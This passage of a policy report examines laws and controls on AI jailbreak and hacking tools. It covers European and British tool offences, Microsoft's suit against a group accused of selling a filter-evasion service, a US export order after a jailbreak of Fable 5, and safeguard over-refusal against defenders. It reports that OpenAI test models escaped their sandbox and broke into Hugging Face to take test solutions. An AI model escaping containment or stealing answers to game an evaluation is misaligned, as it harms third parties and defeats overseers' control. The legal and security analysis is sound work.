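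Regulators now control benchtop DNA synthesizers, even though they are general equipment, because they let users make DNA without ordering it from a company that can check the order. The same reasoning would not cover DSPy or Hermes Agent when they run on a hosted model, since every request still goes to a provider that can refuse it. An open-weight model is much closer to a benchtop synthesizer, because it lets people do privately what they would otherwise have to request from a company. A jailbreak is more like a disguised DNA order, since the request still goes through a supplier but gets past its checks.

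The rule for synthesizers would be hard to apply to software. A manufacturer can build the check into a synthesizer, and few owners could remove it without damaging the machine. Users could delete a similar check from Hermes Agent as easily as a filter from DSPy. Older versions without the check are a problem in both fields, but old synthesizers eventually wear out, while an old copy of an agent framework can work indefinitely and be copied any number of times.

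Free software also has no supplier that receives orders, since GitHub and PyPI deliver the same files to everyone. The closest equivalent to a DNA supplier is the company that hosts the model, because it receives individual requests from customers with accounts. But it has far more requests to check than a DNA supplier has orders, and DNA customers already expect to wait for delivery. In May 2026 Hermes Agent sent 224 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter alone. If the average request used 10,000 tokens (an invented figure), that would be about 22 million requests a day. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce more than 220,000 false alarms a day, too many for people to examine.

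Requests to an AI model are also harder to interpret than DNA orders. If an order matches a toxin gene, the supplier has a definite reason to ask questions, although the match doesn't show what the customer intends. A single request to search code for flaws gives a model provider no such reason, so the provider may have to look at a long series of requests before the purpose becomes clear, and by then the attack may have succeeded.

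Funding conditions would work even less well for AI tools. The government could require universities to review research on automated jailbreaks before it paid for the work, but BabidiGhost had no grant, so this would not have affected it. The condition would mainly affect researchers who look for weaknesses to fix them.

Rules for lawful biology laboratories are still worthwhile because those laboratories can cause a disaster by accident, which was one of the NSABB's reasons for caution in 2011. Suppose, for illustration, that accidents at funded laboratories cause 60% of the expected harm from dangerous pathogens and deliberate attacks by outsiders cause the rest. A policy that halved the accidents would remove 30% of the harm even if no attacker obeyed it. If accidents by funded researchers caused only 4% of the harm from attack software, the same policy would remove 2%. Agents do cause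 accidents, but in the Hermes Agent cases, people did most of the damage deliberately.

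## Criminal and civil law on tools made for wrongdoing

Prosecutors don't need a law about tools to charge someone like BabidiGhost, because breaking into other people's computers is already a crime in most countries. Laws on tools are meant for people who supply attackers but don't attack anyone themselves, like the group behind the toolkit used to jailbreak his model. These suppliers are hard to tell apart from the makers of ordinary software and security tools, and legislators have tried several tests for doing so.

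### The Budapest Convention's primary-design test

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, which countries began signing in Budapest in 2001, requires its members to outlaw breaking into computers, intercepting private data, and damaging data or systems. Article 6 also requires them to outlaw making, selling, importing, distributing or possessing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for one of those crimes, if the person intends it to be used for such a crime.

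Suppose a student writes a program that only steals passwords and gives it to a bank's security team for an agreed test. The student does not commit the Article 6 offence because, although the program is designed primarily for crime, the student does not intend one. A hacker who gives an accomplice an ordinary network scanner for a break-in does not commit the offence either, because the scanner was not designed primarily for crime. The hacker could still be guilty of helping with the break-in.

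Article 6 also expressly exempts authorised testing and protection of computer systems. The convention's explanatory report describes the primary-design test as a compromise. The drafters considered covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could almost never prove this. They also rejected covering every program that a criminal might use. They expected their wording to "usually exclude dual-use devices", so some of these devices could still be covered.

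Countries may opt out of most of Article 6, including its provisions on software, but they must still punish people who sell or distribute passwords and access codes for use in a crime. This suggests that governments found it easier to agree about stolen credentials than about software.

The main limit of Article 6 for AI tools is that it depends on the underlying crimes. It covers a program for jailbreaking a model only if jailbreaking is itself one of those crimes, or if someone designed the program primarily to help commit one. As under the American hacking law, it is uncertain whether a user who jailbreaks a model from their own account gains illegal access.

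### The British test: "likely to be used"

British law is broader. Parliament added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act through a 2006 provision called *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in computer misuse offences*. The current text, published under the heading *Computer misuse offences*, covers any "article", including a program or electronic data. It has three parts:

- **Intent.** A person may not make, adapt, supply or offer an article intending it to help with a computer misuse offence.
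- **Belief.** A person may not supply or offer an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for such an offence.
- **Obtaining.** A person may not obtain an article to use it for such an offence or to supply it for that purpose. The 2006 version covered only people who planned to supply it.

The maximum sentence under section 3A is two years. The section doesn't require a tool to be designed primarily for crime, so an ordinary program can qualify if the supplier intends it to be used for a crime or believes it is likely to be. It has no express exemption for testers. They rely on the fact that a test with the owner's permission is not an offence, so a tool supplied for that test is not supplied for a crime.

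This works well when a developer gives a tool to one client, but less well when the developer posts it publicly. Suppose 1,000 people download a testing tool and each has a 0.5% chance of misusing it. Any one copy will probably never be misused, but the chance that at least one will be is 99.3% (1 − 0.995^1000). The section does not specify whether "likely" refers to each copy or to all of them together. If it refers to all of them together, almost every popular security tool would be at risk.

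Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales, reduces this risk. Prosecutors should consider whether someone developed the article primarily and deliberately to commit an offence, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it lawfully. In practice, this brings back much of the primary-design test. However, the Service can change its guidance without Parliament's approval, and the guidance does not bind courts.

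### Germany's "hacker paragraph"

Germany implemented Article 6 in August 2007 through section 202c of its Criminal Code. The section applies to anyone who prepares certain computer crimes by making, obtaining, selling or distributing programs "whose purpose is the commission of such an offence" (in translation). The maximum sentence was originally one year.

Security specialists worried about the word "purpose". The government had explained that crime need only be one of a program's purposes. A parliamentary committee then tried to reassure the industry by stating that the section should follow the primary-design test in Article 6, but left the text unchanged.

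Three people challenged the law in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. One managed a company that tested clients' networks, sometimes with malicious programs from anonymous hacker forums. Another was a Berlin professor who gave students security tools and had heard that a few misused them. The third used Linux and feared that installing a common network scanner was now a crime.

In May 2009 the court refused to take up the complaints (BVerfG 2009). It left section 202c in force but held that none of the three complainants was at risk, because the section was much narrower than they feared. It covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of using it for the listed crimes. There must also be outward evidence of that intention, either in the program itself or in sales practices and advertising clearly aimed at illegal use.

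A program therefore does not fall under section 202c just because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. The court compared the section with German counterfeiting law, which legal commentators read as excluding a good colour photocopier because people can also use it lawfully. On this reading, section 202c did not cover the professor's tools or the Linux user's scanner.

The company's malicious programs probably had a criminal purpose, but the testers did not intend to prepare a crime, because their clients had agreed to the tests. They could lawfully obtain such programs, even from dubious forums. The court suggested that they record their procedures and their clients' permission.

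People who publish programs have weaker protection. A person can meet the intent requirement of section 202c of the German Criminal Code by expecting that others may use a criminal program unlawfully and accepting that outcome, even without wanting it. The Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) agreed with the justice ministry that posting such a program on the open internet could suggest this state of mind, because the person no longer knows who will receive it. Under American export law, by contrast, posting a program publicly takes it outside the licensing rules.

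### Prosecutions and deterred research

Some German researchers abandoned or withdrew work because of section 202c before the court narrowed its broad wording. In 2007 the lead developer of KisMAC, a program for finding and testing wireless networks, left the project. Another researcher, Stefan Esser, took down exploits he had published for flaws in the programming language PHP. Because of their timing, these reactions are better evidence about the effects of unclear laws than about section 202c as it now stands.

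The wording also made it easy to accuse defenders. Feil Rechtsanwälte's *Hacker-Paragraph* (2007), a note by a Hanover law firm, describes a criminal complaint that the magazine TecChannel filed against Germany's information security agency for promoting a password-cracking program, which administrators use to find weak passwords. The complaint was only an accusation, but it showed how much the section seemed to cover.

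French courts went further, convicting the head of a security consultancy who had used its public website to publish details of how to exploit software flaws. French law banned making such material available without a legitimate reason. An appeal court in Montpellier fined him €1,000, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in October 2009. The judges counted his expertise against him, reasoning that he must have known that readers could misuse the information.

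The best-known British convictions are of people who sold to criminals. Adam Mudd built and sold a service for knocking websites offline, and also used it himself. He received a two-year sentence in 2017 for offences that included supplying an article for computer misuse. Goncalo Esteves sold software for disguising malicious programs and a service that tested whether antivirus products would detect them. He received a two-year sentence in 2018 for computer misuse and money laundering.

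The American case of Taylor Huddleston is closer to dual-use software. He wrote a program for controlling computers remotely, as administrators also need to do, and sold it on a hacking forum. He pleaded guilty to helping others break into computers and was sentenced to 33 months in prison in 2018. In all three cases, prosecutors could point to paying customers and to what the seller had offered them. Someone who posts free code with a note about responsible use leaves much less evidence.

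### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft filed a civil suit in a federal court in Virginia against ten unidentified defendants, whom it accused of selling a way around AI safeguards. It later called the network Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' access keys, some of which had been exposed on public websites, and used them to enter accounts on the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Members allegedly wrote software that sent requests through these accounts and helped users evade the filters, then sold access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

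Microsoft relied on several laws at once:

| Legal ground | What it covers in this case |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entering accounts with stolen keys |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Getting around technical protections on Microsoft's software |
| Trademark law | Misusing Microsoft's marks |
| Racketeering law | Running the scheme as an organised enterprise |
| Virginia common law | Interfering with Microsoft's property and its contracts |

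The court issued a preliminary injunction and let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft reported that members then began blaming one another, some by writing to its lawyers. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations, and it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors. No court had yet reached a final judgment on the allegations.

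Most of Microsoft's case depends on the stolen keys and the sales. If one of the programmers had published only the filter-evading part of the software, for free and for people to use with their own accounts, Microsoft could not claim that the programmer had entered customers' accounts. Its racketeering claim could not rely on theft or income either. Users would still be breaking Microsoft's terms of service, but that is usually a matter of contract.

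The copyright claim would be the most likely to survive. US copyright law bans tools that get around technical locks on protected works. The ban applies if the maker designed the tool primarily for that purpose, if the tool has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for that purpose. Microsoft would have to show that a filter on harmful requests controls access to a copyrighted work. This is doubtful because the filter mainly controls what the model produces. A preliminary injunction does not settle that question.

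### Britain's offence on AI abuse-image tools

Britain has gone furthest in criminalising a class of AI tool. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt anything "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years. Similar sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so both a model and a file of instructions could qualify.

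Before the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the law banned child abuse images but not the AI models that offenders had tuned to make them. The government's factsheet on the Act explains that offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, then sell the tuned models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, discovered a web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims.

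According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" because it targets people who optimise models for abuse. The Act contains no exemption for developers. Their protection depends on the words "made or adapted for use for", which probably exclude a general image model that someone else misuses. The word "primarily" does not appear, so it is less clear whether the offence covers a model adapted for several purposes, including abuse.

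A person who possessed or supplied such a tool has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. Prosecutors do not have to prove knowledge. Other defences cover work to prevent or investigate crime, and the work of the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. A company that merely hosts a user's file is not liable if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. A code host would therefore have a legal reason to act on a specific report, without having to inspect every upload.

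Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that the law blocked companies from testing whether their models could produce abuse images, or exposed them to serious legal risk if they did. As a result, they could not find out whether their safeguards worked. A separate provision of the Act lets ministers create a defence for authorised testers. The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates for authorisation. According to a memorandum submitted to UK Parliament, both houses must approve the regulations that set up the defence. An independent researcher without authorisation would have to prove that the work was done to prevent crime.

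The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law in spring 2026, but section 72 was still not in force in late August, so nobody can yet judge how well it works. Under the Act's commencement rules, the section takes effect only when the Home Secretary or another secretary of state sets a date.

Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make or supply tools for generating fake intimate images of people. The offence applies if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use. Defendants can escape liability by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without the consent of the person shown. In October the Home Office issued guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), which refers to "nudification tools".

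Section 72 is a direct precedent for banning an AI tool because of what someone adapted it to do. Copying its wording for jailbreaking tools would be risky, however, because red teams use them lawfully. Many red-team members could be committing a crime just by possessing these tools until a minister authorised their work.

### Three hypothetical publishers

Anna publishes a free prompt optimizer like DSPy, with examples that show how to sort customer messages. Ben publishes the same optimizer with an add-on for jailbreaking models, much as Nous Research does with Hermes Agent, and recommends it for red-teaming. Carla charges a monthly fee for a service that gets commercial models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse, and advertises it to criminals.

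The table gives the likely result under each test, assuming that a country has copied Article 6 into its own law and that section 72 is in force. These results are interpretations, since no court appears to have decided a case like Anna's or Ben's.

| Test | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Article 6 | No offence | Probably no offence | Uncertain, but probably an offence if she uses stolen accounts |
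| UK section 3A | Probably no offence | Uncertain | Probably an offence |
| German section 202c | No offence | Probably no offence | Uncertain, but probably an offence if she uses stolen accounts |
| UK section 72 | No offence | An offence only if he adapted the add-on for abuse images | An offence only if she adapted the service for abuse images |
| Civil claims like Microsoft's | No claim | Weak and uncertain | Strong if she uses stolen accounts, otherwise uncertain |

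Anna is safe under every test that looks at design, because she built the optimizer for ordinary work. Only section 3A leaves her liability in doubt. If millions of people download her program, she may well believe that one of them will use it to help with a crime. A court would probably not convict her on that basis, but the words "likely to be used" do not rule out a conviction.

Ben's liability depends on what his add-on is for. He designed it to get past a model's safeguards, and doing that may not be a computer crime. Under section 202c, a prosecutor would have to show that the add-on's purpose was to commit a listed crime, such as gaining access to protected data. Getting a model to write a new answer does not easily fit that description, though getting it to reveal another customer's files would fit better. Section 3A is a greater risk for Ben because it also covers articles that "assist"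 an offence. If he believes that intruders are likely to use his add-on to get malicious software written, he could be guilty even if the jailbreak itself is legal.

Some commentators on German counterfeiting law argue that it covers a program only if the program contains a distinct module useful solely for forgery. A court that applied the same reasoning to Ben's two files would examine the add-on separately, and Ben could withdraw it without withdrawing the optimizer.

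Carla is the easiest to convict because of her advertising, which shows what she believed about her customers and is the kind of outward evidence the German court wanted. But a conviction still needs an underlying crime. If customers use their own accounts and ask only for offensive jokes, she may only have helped them break a contract. If her service runs on stolen accounts, she doesn't have that defence, because each request uses someone else's account without permission.

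### The problem of proving intent

Critics of the narrower tests usually object that intent is hard to prove. A criminal could publish the same add-on as Ben, with the same recommendation about red-teaming, and a prosecutor would have little evidence besides the file. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, made the related argument in its statement to the German court that a program's purpose depends entirely on the situation in which someone uses it. A test based on likely misuse or technical capability would spare prosecutors from guessing what the author was thinking.

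Defenders reply that such tests catch them too. The French consultant lost his case although he published as a security specialist. AI companies could not safely test their own models for abuse images. The club also argued that section 202c would make security work harder but hardly limit criminals, who could get their programs from abroad.

The convictions of Mudd, Esteves and Huddleston suggest that prosecutors can often prove intent against sellers, who need to tell customers what they are buying. Intent is much harder to prove against people who give tools away. But a broader test would be least reliable in those cases, because researchers also publish free attack tools. For jailbreaking add-ons, it seems better to keep an intent requirement and let some malicious publishers escape than to let Ben's conviction depend on a guess about his users. The case for a broader test is stronger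 when a tool has almost no lawful use, as with the models covered by section 72.

An easier test would also do nothing about publishers whom the police cannot identify or arrest. Microsoft needed a court order and its own investigators to name four members of Storm-2139, who were in four different countries.

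## Controlling the model instead: the Fable export order and the Hugging Face breach

The police may never find the person who published an attack tool, but they can find the company that runs a commercial model, and that company can cut off every user at once. In June 2026 the US government used this kind of control on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A month later an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets, and the safeguards on commercial models hindered the company's security team.

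### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It released Fable to the public with classifiers that block many cybersecurity requests. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own software.

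Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak of Fable within two days and reported it to Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, whom he told that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

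The two sides describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including Anthropic's foreign employees, unless the government granted a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone.

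The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter about Mythos. The letter removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

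*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that, under the terms, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to some future models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before release.

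Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Officials considered the jailbreak a threat to national security. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had only led Fable to find software flaws that weaker models could find too. In the company's tests, several other models, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China, found the same flaws. The Amazon report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit.

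Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report, also thought the government's response was far out of line with what the report contained. She said models needed to be able to help defenders in exactly this way.

The government has said less about its own evidence. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also part of the Department of Commerce. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre later tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Nothing published so far suggests that the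 Amazon researchers had found a dangerous gap in the safeguards, although even strong safeguards can have one.

### The legal instrument

The 12 June letter was an "is informed" letter, which the bureau uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler said such letters don't necessarily go through the review by other departments that licence applications receive.

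Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for the export order. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The department had never used that power, according to an export control expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second was a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

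The main legal doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model stays on its American server and only the answer crosses the border. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and it treats penetration-testing software on an American server the same way. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which implies that it lacked that power.

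The government could respond that access gives away more than individual answers, because a foreign company can use it to copy some of a model's abilities. The company sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the replies, a practice known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Export rules let companies give foreign nationals in the United States the finished, machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make the program controlled technology, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers controlled technology.

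Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on that argument.

### What a provider can do

The case for acting on the model is that it runs on the provider's computers. Fable went offline for everyone within five hours of the letter. No order could have taken Hermes Agent offline, because it has tens of thousands of forks.

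Providers also have milder options. They can refuse a single request, and when Fable's classifiers block one, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it. They can keep records, as Anthropic does by requiring 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable to investigate jailbreaks, although it loses some customer goodwill by doing so. They can suspend an account, as OpenAI did in the Unit 42 case. Their fixes also reach every user at once, whereas many DSPy users are still on an old version.

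All of this depends on recognising an attack. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The two models objected only ten times in more than 1,000 sessions. He claimed to be an authorised tester, and neither provider appears to have checked. Both models were several months old when the report came out, and Fable's classifiers are stricter, so a newer model might have stopped him more often, but it would also have stopped more genuine testers, because their requests look the same.

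In its protest on 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that there had been no transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

### Objections to the order

The order covered every foreign national, although its stated concern was military intelligence in only a few countries. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, companies could release almost no models, since testers can jailbreak every leading model to some extent.

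An administration official gave Axios a partial answer: other models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. On that view, a jailbreak of Fable is more worrying than the same jailbreak of a weaker model, because further work on it might release abilities the weaker model lacks. That is a reasonable basis for a quick investigation but a weaker one for an 18-day ban, since the reported technique had not released any such abilities.

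Some critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that governments can use export controls and model reviews to discipline companies as well as to protect the public.

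There is also evidence of a security motive. The government asked OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable's release. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Outsiders have only a private letter to go on, so they cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

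The export order's effect on other companies may outlast the order itself. The executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the arrangement. One person familiar with the events called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". People complain about GitHub's power over researchers, but GitHub at least publishes its rules and hears appeals.

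Whoever controls the model also decides who may use it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban shut out cyber defenders in allied countries and that the first organisations to regain access to Mythos were all American. The Stimson Center expects some governments to conclude that they cannot rely on American models and to turn to Chinese ones.

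Companies can also restrict their models without a government order. When Anthropic launched Fable, the model switched to weaker answers if a request looked like distillation, with no notice to the user. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later, after AI researchers complained.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems, reached some internal datasets and obtained several credentials. The company found no sign that the agent had tampered with public models or datasets, and did not know which model had powered it.

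Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the attack during a test. OpenAI was measuring how well they could exploit software flaws, so it had reduced their tendency to refuse and left off the classifiers that normally block such work. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the open internet, but they used a previously unknown flaw to get out. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and broke in to take them.

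No criminal was involved in the breach, and OpenAI's own controls failed. Refusing customers and suspending accounts would have made no difference, because the models were attacking from inside OpenAI's research systems. A government that relies on providers to control dangerous models therefore also has to ask how they contain those models before release. OpenAI has since tightened its test infrastructure, which has slowed its research somewhat, and is working with two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

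Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions with leading commercial AI models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), and ran it on its own machines. The team finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

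### What the blocked analysis is evidence of

The episode shows that safeguards can block a defender during a real incident. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), White House adviser David Sacks cites the incident as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in the same article that defenders need models they can use without asking permission. Delangue's business depends on open models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before.

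His own company's disclosure was more cautious, describing the problem as a gap to plan for and "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

One incident cannot show how often safeguards block defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates, so Hugging Face's experience was not isolated, but this is not a measured rate. Hugging Face also did not say how long the blocked requests delayed it. A 20-minute delay would have been a nuisance, while losing a day with an intruder still in the network would have been much more serious.

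The comparison with GLM-5.2 is also imperfect. Hugging Face ran the model itself, which kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. That might have been the better choice even if it could have used any commercial model. Few victims have the staff and equipment to do the same at short notice, so a town hall that loses access to a commercial model may have no alternative.

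Finally, the blocked requests show only how the safeguards hindered defenders. The same safeguards may have stopped several criminals that week, and nobody would have published a disclosure about them. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) notes that attackers in recent breaches had fooled models into believing they were doing defensive work. A provider that relaxed its safeguards for anyone who claimed to be a defender would help those attackers too.

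### Vetted access for defenders

Shrenik Kothari, an investment analyst quoted in the same article, proposed replacing one set of refusals for everybody with "controlled capability allocation". OpenAI and Anthropic had already begun to do this. Each company checks a customer before relaxing some safeguards for that customer's account.

OpenAI already had a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber when its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a specialised model in May. In August the company introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders, and split Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak customers also got GPT-6 Astra first in September, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Astra was the first of its models that OpenAI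 rated as having critical cybersecurity capability, so the early access gave defenders a head start much like the one selected sites got with SATAN in 1995.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of access until 6 October 2026, when the company introduced three tiers and added Mythos models. By November it also included the newest of these, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. The two programmes compare as follows:

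| | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Security professionals with paid access, including through cloud services |
| What the company considers | The applicant's organisation, security skills, planned defensive work and evidence of trustworthiness | Whether the applicant does legitimate security work that the safeguards interrupt |
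| Conditions | Approved internal users and work only | Anthropic must be able to retain data (as of July 2026) |
| Who cannot use it | Customers of the approved organisation, and other third parties | Users of the free plan |

Customers don't need approval to look for flaws in their own code, fix known problems or sort security alerts with Anthropic's generally available models. But Anthropic's classifiers may interrupt work such as analysing malicious software or checking whether an exploit works. Analysing Hugging Face's log, which contained real attack commands, was much closer to this second kind of work.

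Vetting provides the verification that the safeguards lacked in the case Uren describes. A model cannot verify the statement "I am authorised to do this", but a company can ask for evidence before the conversation begins. Monitoring still matters after approval, because vetting checks the customer and not each later use. An approved employee could misuse the access, or a criminal could steal it, as Storm-2139 allegedly did with the keys of Microsoft's customers.

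Organisations that have not applied before they need access are the most likely to be left out. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the breach, and it warns that it reviews each request and that approval is not automatic. An organisation that discovers an intruder on a Saturday night may have to wait. Both companies could reduce this problem with an emergency channel that gives known organisations a few days' access while staff finish the checks.

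A small organisation such as a village council has no security team to put forward for vetting, so it buys protection from a specialist firm. OpenAI's terms bar the firm from building its vetted access into a product for the council. This stops firms from passing a powerful model to people OpenAI has never checked, but it also keeps the benefits from places like the 13 town halls whose files BabidiGhost stole.

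Some defenders cannot let a provider keep their data, for legal or commercial reasons. In July Anthropic told organisations with a no-retention agreement that they could create a separate workspace with retention switched on, but this does not help if they need to analyse the sensitive material itself. For volunteers who maintain free software, money may be a bigger obstacle than credentials. For them, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security work.

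### The open-weight objection

Even the strictest provider can control only its own models. Uren argues that routine hacking no longer requires the best models, and that the hacker with 14 victims could now automate his work just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local machine. Uren recommends that governments spend less effort restricting models and more securing networks.

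Anthropic's defence of Fable supports him. If Kimi K2.7 could find every flaw in the Amazon report, withdrawing Fable did not stop anyone from finding them. Hugging Face's success with GLM-5.2 also supports him, since an attacker can download the model as easily as a defender can. Most of the attacks in the Hermes Agent cases and in the NCSC's report used known flaws and weak passwords, which an attacker hardly needs a model like Mythos to exploit.

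The evidence is weaker for difficult attacks. Uren cites an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, released in January 2026, with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both about two months older. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. Uren also concedes that open-weight models could not yet run a whole campaign on request and mainly helped experts work faster. OpenAI's models, by contrast, found previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems and combined them without anyone directing the attack.

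Attackers sometimes use hosted models even when they could run open-weight ones themselves. The operator in Unit 42's report, for example, used DeepSeek's hosted service. Hosted models are more convenient because running a large model privately takes equipment and some skill. Controls at providers can catch these attackers if the lenient providers adopt them too.

How much the controls achieve depends on three shares:

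reduction in attacks = share using strict providers × share of those blocked × share of the blocked who cannot switch

Suppose 60% of attackers use strict providers, whose safeguards block 80% of them. For ordinary attacks, three-quarters of the blocked attackers switch successfully to an open-weight model, so the safeguards reduce attacks by 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 12%. For attacks that need the best models, only a quarter can switch, so the reduction is 36%. These figures are invented, but they show why a safeguard that is nearly useless against password theft can still be worth having against the discovery of new flaws.

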